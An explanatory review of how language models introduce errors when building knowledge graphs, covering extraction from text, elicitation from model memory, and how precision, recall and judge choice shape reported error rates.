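# How errors spread when language models fill knowledge graphs

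## What a knowledge graph is and how model-made facts enter it

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples, which are short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Vienna, capital of, Austria). Search engines use knowledge graphs to answer queries about people, places and products, and companies use them to combine records from many sources. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now write a growing share of the triples. A developer gives the model a set of documents, or only a topic, and the model returns triples. Other programs then read those triples, often without checking the documents.

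Knowledge graphs are much older than language models. In *Machine Knowledge*, a book-length survey, Weikum, Dong and colleagues (2021) start their history with the collections that researchers wrote by hand in the 1980s and 1990s. In the 2000s, projects such as DBpedia and YAGO began harvesting facts from the web automatically, and Google and other large companies later built their own graphs. Weikum, Dong and colleagues also set a demanding standard, that a knowledge base should contain fewer invalid statements than an expert-curated collection would. Language models write graphs in the same formats, but those graphs may not meet that standard. In *TRIAGE*, TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026) argue that evaluation has not kept up with the shift from experts to models.

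### Triples, nodes, relations and schema

Five triples are enough for a small graph:

- (Albert Einstein, born in, Ulm)
- (Ulm, located in, Germany)
- (Albert Einstein, developed, theory of relativity)
- (Albert Einstein, won, Nobel Prize in Physics)
- (Albert Einstein, type, physicist)

Einstein, Ulm and the rest are entities, and each entity has one node. A relation is a labelled arrow from one node to another. A program can follow the arrows from Einstein to Ulm and from Ulm to Germany to work out that Einstein was born in Germany, which no single triple states. The last triple assigns Einstein to a type. The schema lists the permitted types and relations, and the type of entity allowed at each end of a relation. For example, "born in" must go from a person to a place. A program can use the schema to reject (Ulm, born in, Albert Einstein), but not (Albert Einstein, born in, Munich), which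 is false but has the correct types.

A triple holds only two things and one link between them. Weikum and colleagues illustrate the problem with Marie Curie, who won Nobel Prizes in physics in 1903 and in chemistry in 1911. If a program splits those facts into separate pairs (Curie and 1903, Curie and 1911, Curie and physics, Curie and chemistry), nobody can tell which year goes with which field. The standard workaround gives each award its own node and attaches the year and field to it, which makes the graph more tedious to query. According to *A2RAG* (2026), graphs built from text usually capture who is related to what but often miss the qualifiers on which correctness depends.

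Knowledge graphs are designed to store positive statements. Under the open-world assumption, a missing triple means "unknown" rather than "false". RDF, the web standard for triples, has no direct way to record that a triple is false.

### From a sentence to an answer

*LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what can go wrong with the sentence "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity", which becomes the triple (Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, theory of relativity). The example is an illustration, not logged output from a particular model. The original sentence is correct, because Einstein's 1921 physics prize singled out the law of the photoelectric effect.

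The process from source to answer has six stages: the source, candidate triples, entity resolution, storage, retrieval and use. When the source is a text, the second stage is extraction. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a typical extraction prompt, which defined 96 relations and told the model to return the entities in a document, the facts that link them, the sentences that serve as evidence and a confidence value. The Einstein sentence fits such a prompt badly because it is a denial and the format is designed for positive facts. To avoid an error, a model would have to return nothing about the reason for the prize or invent a relation such as "did not win Nobel Prize for". An incorrect extraction would keep the two names and the relation but drop the "not".

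The next step is entity resolution, in which a program decides whether "Einstein" in this sentence is the "Albert Einstein" already in the graph. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) leaves this decision to a language model, which receives the new name, its triple and the most similar existing entities with their descriptions. The model picks a match, labels the entity as new or abstains. In a run about California, the system merged five names for BART, the Bay Area's rail network, and kept Adobe the software company separate from adobe the building material. For the Einstein triple, a correct match makes the earlier mistake worse, because it attaches the false fact to a well-connected node beside several true ones, where many queries will reach it.

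The database then stores the triple, with or without a pointer to the original sentence. Later a user asks what Einstein won the Nobel Prize for. The retrieval program finds the Einstein node, collects the triples around it and passes them to a language model, which answers "the theory of relativity". This method is called GraphRAG (graph retrieval-augmented generation). The answer follows from the evidence the model received, which didn't include the original sentence. Zhuang and colleagues propose a graph without relations, which links entities only to the sentences and passages that mention them. Retrieval then returns the original wording, including the word "not".

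### Facts with no source text

Model-made facts also enter knowledge graphs through elicitation, in which a model states triples from its own memory. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) describes the procedure. The model is first prompted for triples about one seed entity. It then picks out the named entities among the objects, each of these becomes a new subject, and the process repeats. An early large run used the 2024 model GPT-4o-mini and started from the engineer Vannevar Bush. It produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities in 27 hours, for $3,500. With GPTKB Studio, anyone with access to a model can now start a smaller run from a browser.

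One of its showcase graphs, which OpenAI's recent model GPT-6-Luna filled, contains the triple (Transamerica Pyramid, hasArchitecturalFeature, "Two wings near the base"). The San Francisco skyscraper's two wings are actually near the top. Unlike the Einstein triple, this one has no source sentence for an auditor to check. Giordano and colleagues state that their tool collects false beliefs along with true ones and that checking them takes outside evidence. Once in the database, an elicited triple has the same form as an extracted one.

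The two routes can also overlap. A model given the Einstein sentence might return (Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, photoelectric effect), which is not in the sentence and can only have come from the model's memory.

### What reads the graph

Question answering is the most direct use of the graph, and systems differ in what they retrieve from it. As TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues explain, Microsoft's original GraphRAG system sorts the nodes into communities and has a model summarize each one in advance. LightRAG fetches the entities that best match keywords in the question, along with their immediate neighbours. PathRAG fetches chains of links between entities. The Einstein triple could reach the answering model through any of these systems, though in Microsoft's it would be part of a prose summary, which probably makes it harder to spot.

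Knowledge graphs are also used for statistics. An analyst may count the laureates in a graph, or measure how densely a network of people and organisations is connected, as Cai and O'Connor (2025) do in *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*. One false triple seldom changes a total much, but many errors in the same direction do.

Trained predictors learn from the stored triples to infer missing ones. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Niu, Li and Lin, 2025) cites a figure of 75% for the share of people in Freebase, an older public graph, who have no recorded nationality. A predictor might infer David's nationality from the triples (David, born in, San Francisco) and (San Francisco, located in, California). It learns from wrong triples in the same way. *A Unified Benchmark for Evaluating Knowledge Graph Construction Methods*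 (2026) lists one such triple from a text-derived graph, (Kit method, solve, Cell Survival), although the method measures cell survival.

The newest of these uses is memory for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that keep a user's facts, preferences and goals between sessions as nodes and links outside the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same steps as for documents, in which a model turns each new observation into triples and the system merges them into the graph. According to *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), what the agent retrieves affects its behaviour mainly by being added to its prompt. If a user mentions not being allergic to penicillin and the system drops the "not" when storing this, every later session could start from the wrong medical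 fact.

A stored triple tends to get more trust than the same claim from a chatbot. The chatbot's sentence visibly comes from a source known for mistakes, may include a "probably", and has other sentences around it that help a reader judge it. The Einstein triple has no visible author, hedge or context, and it looks exactly like a triple that an expert checked. People are also in the habit of using knowledge graphs as a reference. Weikum and colleagues describe using them to clean other data. If a music database lists Jeff Bezos as a Grammy winner, for example, a graph that lists him as a businessperson and not as a musician shows that the entry is probably wrong. Software that works this way assumes the graph is right whenever the two disagree. Errors in the graph are also hard to notice. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues point out that current GraphRAG systems have no checks at the separate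 stages, so a failure stays invisible until an answer comes out wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how much extra trust a triple gets, so the argument rests only on the format of triples and the habit of using graphs as a reference.

### Supported, true, or in the answer key

Researchers usually report the quality of a graph as precision, recall and F1. Suppose a model reads a document and stores ten triples, of which seven are right, while the document contains fourteen right triples in all. Precision is the share of stored triples that are right, 7/10 or 0.70. Recall is the share of right triples that the model stored, 7/14 or 0.50. F1 is their harmonic mean:

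F1 = 2 × 0.70 × 0.50 / (0.70 + 0.50) ≈ 0.58

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two. A model therefore cannot get a high F1 by storing only the triple it assigns the highest confidence, or by storing every triple it can generate.

All of this depends on what "right" means. A triple can be right in the sense that the source supports it, that it is true, or that it appears in the benchmark's answer key, the list of triples that annotators marked for each document. A triple is often right in one sense but wrong in another, as four imaginary cases show.

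| Triple and source | Does the source support it? | Is it true? | Is it in the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, theory of relativity), from the Einstein sentence | No | No | No |
| The same triple, from a magazine article that makes this mistake | Yes | No | Probably |
| (Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, photoelectric effect), from the Einstein sentence | No | Yes | No |
| (Einstein, developed, theory of relativity), from the Einstein sentence | Yes | Yes | Only if an annotator noticed it |

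The problem in the last row is common in practice. The answer key for DocRED, a widely used extraction benchmark, had so many gaps that other researchers revised it, increasing the number of triples for the same 998 documents from 12,275 to 34,631. Sun (2026), in *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, scored identical outputs from the model GPT-5.2 against both versions. Having the model revise its first answer produced a higher F1 than a single pass on the old key (0.329 against 0.298) but a lower one on the new key (0.272 against 0.286). While revising, the model deleted 6,942 triples, of which 14% were correct by the old key and 31% by the new one. Part of the method's apparent success therefore came from deleting facts that the annotators had missed.

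The revised key has gaps as well. Lin and colleagues used two language models to recheck samples of the triples that it counted as wrong. By their judgement, the document supported 20.5% of these triples when the extractor was Qwen3.5-27B and 15.8% when it was GPT-4.1. If those judgements are correct, precision rises from 0.421 to 0.54 for Qwen and from 0.307 to 0.42 for GPT-4.1. No human checked the judgements, so these are rough estimates. Even if they are accurate, about half of the triples are still wrong by the benchmark's standard, so gaps in the key explain only part of the low scores.

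*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports a much lower error rate, with only 2.4% of 6,014 triples from a research agent found to be anomalous. That analysis compared each triple with the evidence the agent had retrieved, whereas DocRED also requires the right choice among 96 relations and an exact match with what annotators recorded. This difference in scoring explains only part of the gap between the two results, because the tasks and models also differ. Neither result measures how many facts are false, since a triple can match its evidence when the evidence is wrong.

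## Errors made when facts are extracted from text

When a language model turns a document into triples, it can add a fact that the document doesn't contain, reverse a fact, choose the wrong relation, cut a name in the wrong place or leave a fact out. Published error rates for this step range from about 2% to more than 70% of triples. Some of that variation comes from differences in models and documents, but much of it comes from differences in what each study counts as an error.

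### Five kinds of error

An unsupported triple adds something that the source doesn't state. *Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text* (Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model reads a sentence about Einstein's birth in Ulm and his theory of relativity and returns (Albert Einstein, nationality, Swiss). Einstein did hold Swiss citizenship, but researchers call the triple hallucinated because the sentence doesn't mention it. False additions can be just as hard to notice. In an example from *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues, 2026), a report gives net cash as SEK 27.1 billion and the triple gives it as 27.2 billion.

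A reversed triple has the right names in the wrong roles. The research agent in *A Tale of Two Graphs* stored a triple in which misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in Middle Eastern and North African media "exacerbates" legal barriers for transgender people. The causality ran the other way, and the agent changed the relation to "results from" after it retrieved more evidence. *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026) describes models swapping general and specific terms, such as making machine learning a branch of neural networks. A schema can't catch a reversal if both entities have the same type, as when a triple lists the buyer in an acquisition as the company that was bought.

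Choosing the wrong relation is sometimes a minor error. Lin and colleagues looked at 48 errors in which GPT-4.1 had used the relation "location", and in 30 of them the answer key had "located in the administrative territorial entity". Most readers would accept either for a town in a county. Other wrong relations change the meaning completely, for example if a drug "causes" the disease it treats.

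Boundary errors put the start or end of a name in the wrong place. *Large Language Model–Enhanced Drug Repositioning Knowledge Extraction via Long Chain-of-Thought* reports a model that included extra words, such as "mutations", in the names it extracted. A gene could then have two nodes, one for the gene and one for the gene plus "mutations". Of the 26 entity errors in that study, 4 were boundary errors and 10 were phrases that should not have become entities, such as "severe side effects".

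A finished graph does not show which facts were missed during extraction. Yamamoto, Kabal and colleagues, in *Exploring LLM To Extract Knowledge Graph From Academic Abstracts*, ran several extraction tools on a computer science abstract about the security of power grids. None of the tools found any of the three causes that the answer key lists for a "critical issue": interconnected loads, generators and renewable resources.

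### Chunks, relation lists and batches

Many of these errors start with how a program feeds text to the model. Long documents usually go in as chunks. Wesslund and colleagues found that models given whole pages of an annual report left out critical facts, so they used chunks of five sentences with no overlap. But a chunk may begin with "it" or "the company" when the name is in the previous chunk, so the model has to guess the subject or drop the fact. Financial prose makes this worse because it often leaves out who did something, which may be why the study found more unsupported subjects than objects. Facts spread over several sentences also often cause errors in medical text. They accounted for 8 of the 13 triple errors in the drug repositioning study.

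Overlapping chunks help keep facts from being split. *Auditable Financial Knowledge Graphs* (Sarin, Singh and Mehta, 2026), a BlackRock study, used three-page windows that moved forward one page at a time, so a fact that crosses a page boundary appears whole in at least one window. The same fact also appears in several windows, so the program has to merge the duplicates.

When a model must choose from a fixed list of relations and the text expresses one that isn't on the list, it has to skip the fact or use the nearest label. The prompt in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (Jourlin, 2026) ruled out skipping by listing 96 relations and prohibiting "none" and "unknown" as answers. Specialist lists are even harder for models to use. *GraphMERT* (2025) tested a language model on relations from the UMLS, a standard collection of medical terms. The model misread some relations,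 systematically reversed others and filled in from its own background knowledge. According to the paper, explaining every relation in the prompt would be impractical.

Extracting relations without a fixed list of types avoids forcing facts into types that don't fit, but it produces many labels for the same relation. Zhao, Han and Liu (2026), in *Structured knowledge representation of the South China Sea*, had to merge "trade exchanges", "trade connections", "trade communications" and "commercial exchanges" after extraction.

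Batch prompting, in which one request covers several chunks, saves time and money. *Less is More* (2025) identifies batched entity recognition as a source of errors. These errors likely arise because the model attaches a name from one chunk to a fact from another, or skips names as the list gets long. Sarin and colleagues instead split the work on each window into separate requests, first for companies, people and products, then for numbers, and then for four groups of relations. Layout can also mislead a model. Cai and O'Connor worked from a list of club members and had to explain in the prompt that a dash marks a different club.

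### Precision and recall on Re-DocRED

The most detailed recent error rates come from Lin and colleagues, who needed them for an experiment on directing human review. They gave five extractors the list of 96 relations and 500 documents from Re-DocRED, the revised version of DocRED. Each extractor also had to work out which mentions referred to the same entity. A triple counted as correct only if both entities, the relation and its direction matched the answer key, which holds 17,284 facts, about 35 per document.

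| Extractor | Precision | Recall | Uncheckable triples | Precision if all uncheckable are wrong | Precision if all uncheckable are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.528 | 0.223 | 12.6% | 0.461 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning first | 0.510 | 0.200 | 18.8% | 0.414 | 0.603 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.421 | 0.208 | 14.4% | 0.360 | 0.504 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.307 | 0.148 | 15.5% | 0.259 | 0.414 |
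| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.274 | 0.086 | 10.2% | 0.246 | 0.348 |

A triple is uncheckable when at least one of its two entities doesn't match any entity in the key. The unmatched entity may be invented, a name with the wrong boundary, or a real entity that the annotators skipped. The first precision column leaves these triples out. Claude Sonnet 5 got 3,881 of its 7,349 checkable triples right, a precision of 0.528. Counting its 1,064 uncheckable triples as errors lowers precision to 0.461 (3,881/8,413), and counting them all as right raises it to 0.588 (4,945/8,413).

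How uncheckable triples are counted also affects the ranking of the models. Claude Sonnet 5 comes first if they are left out or counted as wrong, but the reasoning version of Qwen overtakes it if they are counted as right. Studies that report a single precision figure without the share of uncheckable triples are therefore hard to compare with others.

Recall is lower than precision for every extractor, partly because the models wrote too few triples. Claude Sonnet 5 returned about 17 per document, so its recall could not have reached 0.5 even if every triple had been right. Formatting failures also lowered recall. The reasoning version of Qwen produced unreadable output for 41 documents, and Lin and colleagues counted every fact in those documents as missed.

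Even combined, the five extractors missed almost two thirds of the facts in the key. They found 6,131, or 35.5%. Lin and colleagues also tried extracting again from 50 documents. A plain second attempt added 54 correct facts across two extractors, rereading randomly chosen passages added 15, and rereading the passages that had yielded the fewest facts added 5.

These results are for particular models in September 2026. Lin and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, only as a judge, so the best current models may extract facts more accurately than the table shows.

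### Why another check found only 2.4% wrong

*A Tale of Two Graphs* found that 2.4% of the triples from the first round of 100 research tasks were anomalous. In 1.48% of all the triples, the relation was connected to the evidence but not directly stated in it. Another 0.65% had no basis in the evidence, which the paper defines as hallucination, and 0.27% distorted the direction or meaning. The agent used seven of the anomalous triples (0.12% of the total) to generate searches before it corrected them. The paper doesn't say whether people or a model judged the triples.

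Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since only the Re-DocRED triples had to match an answer key. The agent also had easier evidence to work from than a full document, because a model had already condensed each web page to the parts relevant to the search. If that model made a mistake, a triple that repeated it would probably pass.

The agent could also word its relations freely. Both "location" and "located in the administrative territorial entity" would pass a check against evidence, but only one matches the answer key. The two language-model judges that Lin and colleagues used attributed 22.7% of Qwen's apparent errors and 20.2% of GPT-4.1's to such differences in convention. They attributed other apparent errors to facts that the annotators had missed.

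These explanations account for only part of the measured errors. If both groups counted as right, precision would rise from 0.42 to roughly 0.67 for Qwen and from 0.31 to roughly 0.56 for GPT-4.1. These estimates are too high, because some of the convention mismatches are real mistakes, and the judges agreed only moderately about relations. Yet even at these levels, about a third of Qwen's checkable triples and more than two fifths of GPT-4.1's would be wrong, compared with 2.4% for the research agent.

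A newer answer key, Re²-DocRED, adds 4,719 facts to the same documents, but precision rises only from 0.421 to 0.426 for Qwen and from 0.307 to 0.311 for GPT-4.1. This is a weak test of how much omissions from the key affect precision, because all the added facts concern pairs of entities that already had a relation in the older key, while most of the omissions the judges found concern pairs that had none.

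The difference between the tasks probably explains the rest of the gap. A research agent can store the obvious facts and ignore the others, and nobody measured what it left out. The Re-DocRED extractors had to work through everything in a document, including facts that depend on several sentences. If the unnamed judges were reliable, 2.4% is a reasonable estimate for short, relevant evidence and free wording, but it is weak evidence about a graph that has to cover whole documents with a fixed schema.

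### Error rates in medicine, finance and research papers

Wesslund and colleagues show that the measured hallucination rate can depend heavily on how hallucination is defined, even for a single graph. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract triples from Volvo's 2024 annual report and first counted a subject as hallucinated if its exact name was missing from the source passage. This test flagged 65.2% of subjects, but most of those were correct because the model had replaced a pronoun or a vague phrase with the proper name. When a second model judged whether the entity was present under another wording, the rate fell to 1.6%. For objects, it fell from 22.5% to 0.24%.

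The lower figures aren't full error rates either. The test checks whether each name is in the passage and whether the relation is on the permitted list, but not whether the passage connects the names in that way, so a reversed triple would pass. The researchers also checked only ten of the second model's decisions by hand, although all ten were correct.

Two medical studies judged whole triples. In *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus* (2026), Xie, Fang and Hu ran four models, mostly from 2024, on 9,978 abstracts about a type of cancer therapy and had two experts assess a sample of the triples. *MedKGent* (2025) used two language models to judge a much larger sample. The table compares their results with the others.

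| Study | Material | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Cancer therapy abstracts | Two experts accepted the triple under a written rubric | 91% of 151 triples |
| *MedKGent* | Medical abstracts | A model judged the triple valid | 85% or 88% of 83,438 triples, depending on the judge |
| Sarin and colleagues | Company filings | GPT-5.5 found support in the stored evidence | 97%, for nodes and triples combined |
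| Yamamoto and colleagues | Three computer science abstracts | The triple had the same meaning as one in the key | Precision 0.14 to 0.82, recall 0.09 to 0.74 |
| Jourlin | 500 samples from Re-DocRED | The relation resembled the one in the key | Precision 0.74, recall 0.67 |

Studies that compare triples with the source report 85% or more, while those that compare them with an answer key mostly report much less. Jourlin's result is an apparent exception. It comes from the same benchmark that Lin and colleagues used, but the task was easier. Each sample apparently had one correct relation and received at most one answer, and the scores are consistent with 335 right answers out of 454. The matching was also loose, because it treated "spouse", "mother" and "father" as synonyms, and likewise "located in" and "contains" for administrative areas. A model could therefore confuse a wife with a mother,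 or reverse a geographical fact, and still score a point.

Human judgement also depends on definitions. The two experts in the cancer study at first agreed on only 55% of 51 triples. They agreed on 92% when they rescored those triples under a written rubric, and on 94% of 100 new ones. A language model judging the first 51 triples rejected 18 of the 48 that the experts accepted. But in *MedKGent*, model judges agreed closely with experts. A rate based on a model judge therefore needs a human check before anyone compares it with another study's rate.

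A graph can also have high precision and still omit a lot. Each of the four models in the cancer study wrote mostly acceptable triples, but even the two most similar graphs shared only about one link in nine. Between 66% and 75% of each model's links appeared in no other model's graph. Some of these differences may come from wording, but the choice of model clearly determines much of what the graph contains.

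Sarin and colleagues measured omissions and report 92% completeness. That score combines the share of reference entities found (weighted 45%), the share of reference relations found (45%) and the share of important entities connected to the rest of the graph (10%). The graph contained 98% of the reference entities, but if every important entity was connected, it contained only about 84% of the reference relations. GPT-5.5 produced the reference, so a fact that both it and the extraction model overlooked wouldn't count as missing.

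Yamamoto and colleagues compared their tools by hand in 2025, which avoids penalising harmless differences in wording. But they used only three abstracts, so the results are unstable. GT2KG had both the lowest precision (0.14) and the highest (0.82).

### What schemas and trained extractors change

Including a schema (or an ontology, which is a detailed schema) in the prompt mainly keeps the relations consistent. Wesslund and colleagues compared a schema they wrote by hand from the Volvo report with schemas that a model built while reading each report. With the handwritten schema, Llama 4 Maverick used relations that weren't in the schema in 7.3% of its triples from the Volvo report and 10.6% of those from the report by Elekta, a medical technology company. With the model-built schemas, it used none. Gemini 2.5 Flash used only relations from the schema in every test.

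This gain in accuracy is smaller than it seems. The evaluation counted any relation not listed in the schema as hallucinated, even if it was in the text, as in (Net cash, driven by, investing activities). A schema built from a document also naturally fits that document. If every report gets its own schema, two schemas may use different names for the same relation, which makes the reports' graphs harder to combine.

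Tiwari and colleagues tested several ways of using a schema with Llama 3, a small model from 2024. On one set of short sentences, a strict prompt that required exact quotations as evidence reached an F1 of 0.42, compared with 0.66 for a relaxed prompt and 0.65 for a step-by-step search with the schema. They conclude that schema constraints alone aren't enough. But they ran the strict prompt on the original model and the other two methods on a version they had fine-tuned (trained further on examples of the task), so the comparison can't separate the effect of the strict schema from that of the training.

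Their evidence for filtering is clearer. They pooled the triples from all three prompts and kept those that passed at least one of three tests: agreement between prompts, a supporting quotation, or names that resembled the text. F1 rose from 0.64 to 0.69, and the share of unlisted relations fell from 8% to 2%. However, the share of unsupported subjects rose from 9% to 12%, probably because the name test accepts loose matches.

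Fine-tuning can greatly improve the extraction of specialised relations. *BioTriplex* fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on annotated articles about genes and diseases. The model's F1 was 0.63, compared with 0.22 without fine-tuning or examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much larger model from early 2025, reached 0.54 with five examples in the prompt. Newer models may need less fine-tuning. The test supplied the entity names and asked only which of 21 relation types applied, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning would reduce boundary errors or missed entities. Part of the gain probably comes from learning the annotators' conventions, such as which of two similar relations they prefer. Learning these raises the score without making the triples more likely to be true.

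## Facts taken from a model's memory instead of a source

Because elicited triples have no source text, auditors have to look for outside evidence, and they often find none. Most of what researchers know about the accuracy of these triples comes from GPTKB, three large graphs that a Dresden group filled from OpenAI models between 2024 and 2026. In the latest graph, a human judge marked 2% of a small sample as false. Judges found more errors in the earlier graphs, but part of the difference comes from how they judged.

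### How one question leads to millions of triples

In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built the first graph with a loop in which each named entity in an answer becomes the subject of a new question. The model classifies each object as a named entity or as a date, number or phrase, and each new name joins a queue of entities to ask about.

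The program went from Vannevar Bush to MIT in one round, to Alan Turing in the next, and to Kyoto in the one after that. Each round is called a layer, and the researchers stopped the run after ten layers.

*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* reprints the prompt with a topic restriction added. The prompt requests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects, allows for only "5 or 10" for less popular ones, and instructs the model to return an empty list for unfamiliar subjects. In the first run, the program queried the model on 5.8 million entities and got a non-empty answer for half. The numbers in the prompt probably influenced how many facts the model returned. About 860,000 entities have ten triples and 66,000 have fifty, and most of the others have close to one of those totals. If the model has learned only three facts about a village, it may well make up others to reach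 ten.

Chance also affects how many triples a model returns. When Hu and colleagues asked a model about Bush 100 times, 52 of the answers had about 21 triples and another 32 had about 38. They ran each of their three large builds only once.

### How an invented entity gets facts of its own

Nothing in this loop checks that an entity exists. The model only decides whether a phrase is a name, so invented names can pass. The model behind the first graph kept adding wrong numbers to real names, which produced entities such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72". It also made up codes for fictional characters, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI".

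In a hypothetical example, a model invents a character called Agent 71 in a triple about a spy series. The program puts the name in the queue and later asks the model for facts about Agent 71. The model could return an empty list, but if it answers, the prompt requires at least one triple that gives the subject's type. The graph then gains (Agent 71, instance of, fictional character), perhaps along with an employer, a nationality and a partner called Agent 72, who also joins the queue. A user who looks up Agent 71 now finds ten facts that fit together, although all of them come from the same invention.

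Judges could not verify that 17% of the entities in the first graph existed, which would be about 490,000 of 2.9 million. Many of these may be real, because the judges saw only five search results for each name and obscure things appear on few web pages. In the latest graph the figure was 2%, or roughly 32,000 entities, and 4.6% among entities missing from Wikidata, the large public graph that volunteers maintain.

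Some models keep inventing entities and never finish. For *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski restricted the loop to ancient Babylon. GPT-4.1-mini finished all ten of its standard runs, with about 11,700 triples in each. Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples, most of them hallucinated, when the researchers stopped it after 96 hours. It had invented Wikidata-style identifiers, such as Q768509, and treated them as entities. A smaller model, Teuken, got stuck on the name "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu", where each extra syllable counted as a new entity. Even GPT-4.1-mini failed to finish in Italian, German and French, because it kept rewording earlier names. In Italian, "government of Elam" led to "government of Elam during the Babylonian period".

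A model that finishes one run may not finish the next. In the same study, gpt-oss-120b finished the Babylon topic in about an hour, with 5,689 triples. In a 2026 test by Giordano and colleagues, it had produced 53,136 triples and was still running at the six-hour limit. Their tool shows the queue as it grows and lets users cap the run.

Repeating a run can remove some random errors. Two runs on Babylon with identical settings had only about a third of their entity names exactly in common, so the researchers kept the triples that appeared in at least three of ten runs. That filter should remove one-off inventions, but a mistake that the model makes every time would remain. The researchers did not measure how many of the triples were true.

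### The three GPTKB builds

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the method with GPT-4.1 in *GPTKB v1.5*. For version 2.0, described in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) used GPT-5.1 and resolved entities while the graph was growing. In their hand checks, 94.5% of the merges and 97.5% of the splits were correct.

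| | First build (2024) | Version 1.5 (2025) | Version 2.0 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 70B | Automated, with web search | Human |
| Triples judged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| True | 31% | 75.5% | 94.5% |
| Plausible | 61% | 5% | 2.5% |
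| Implausible | 1% | Label not used | 1% |
| False | 7% | 19.5% | 2% |

In the first build, "true" meant that the triple followed from the web snippets shown to the judge. "Plausible" meant that the evidence was consistent with the triple but didn't confirm it.

Version 2.0 of the graph has 38,450,135 triples, so a false rate of 2% means about 769,000 false ones. The estimate is based on four false triples in a sample of 200, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 5%, or about 300,000 to 1.9 million triples. None of the triples has a reference attached, so a user can't easily tell which are false. One of the four in the sample, (The Theory of Wages, main subject, unemployment), gives the wrong main subject for a book by the economist John Hicks on how labour markets set wages, and few readers would notice the mistake.

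One of the researchers judged the triples. A second researcher rechecked 100 of them, rated 90% true and 1% false, and agreed with the first on 90. For version 1.5, a manual check of another 100 triples found 75% correct, almost the same as the automated judge's figure, but only 14% incorrect. The rest could not be judged true or false, mostly because parts of them made no sense.

### Why the three results are not one trend

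The table shows no clear trend in accuracy. The share of true triples rises with each build, but the share of false ones nearly triples between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. This is probably because so many triples in the first build were rated "plausible" rather than true or false. If a fifth of those were false, the first build would have had about as many false triples as version 1.5.

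The evidence given to the judge also changed. For the first build, a program searched the web for the subject and object of each triple and gave the judge the top five snippets. The judge for version 1.5 worked in a similar way. For version 2.0, the automated judge wrote its own search queries and also saw a one-sentence description of the subject. A companion paper, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), reports that without the description only 80.0% of triples were judged true and 7.7% false. Those figures are averages over three judges, which disagreed widely, as their separate results in the main paper show.

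| Judge of version 2.0 | Saw the description? | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 200 triples | Apparently | 94.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Language model, own searches | Yes | 92.8% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, own searches | No | 83.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, own searches | No | 76.2% | 19.2% | 1.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, fixed searches | No | 79.9% | 0% | 19.9% |

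The false rate for one graph therefore ranges from 0.5% to 19.9%, depending on the judge. Llama 4 Scout never used the label "plausible", and it probably counted triples as false when its fixed searches found nothing. Its method is also the closest to the one used for version 1.5, where 75.5% of triples were true and 19.5% false. By this rough comparison, GPT-5.1 is about four points more accurate than GPT-4.1, rather than nineteen as in the first table.

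Descriptions can raise the score by helping a judge recognize correct triples. Without a description, a judge can't tell whether a triple about "Munich" concerns the city or the Steven Spielberg film, and may reject a correct triple. But descriptions can also raise the score misleadingly, because GPT-5.1 wrote both them and the triples. If the model has learned something false about a subject, the error can appear in both places and make the triple look better supported than it is. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In their earlier trial without descriptions, a manual check accepted 83.5% of 200 triples from GPT-5.1. Together, the manual checks suggest that between 84% and 95% of the triples are true.

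The 2% false rate has firmer support, since every judge that could choose its own searches found 2% or less of the triples false. However, a judge needs contrary evidence to call a triple false, and the web has little evidence about obscure subjects. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports the same pattern for an encyclopedia that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory. Evidence supported 68.4% of the sampled claims and refuted only 1.2%, while 30.5% were unverifiable. Some of the unverifiable claims must be false, but nobody knows how many.

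Comparisons within a single study are better evidence that models differ. Hu and colleagues had three models state facts about similar numbers of entities, then checked all the facts against the web in the same way. The check confirmed 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o. Llama also judged the triples, which may have raised its score. All three models are from 2024, but the gap between their scores is too large to come from the choice of labels.

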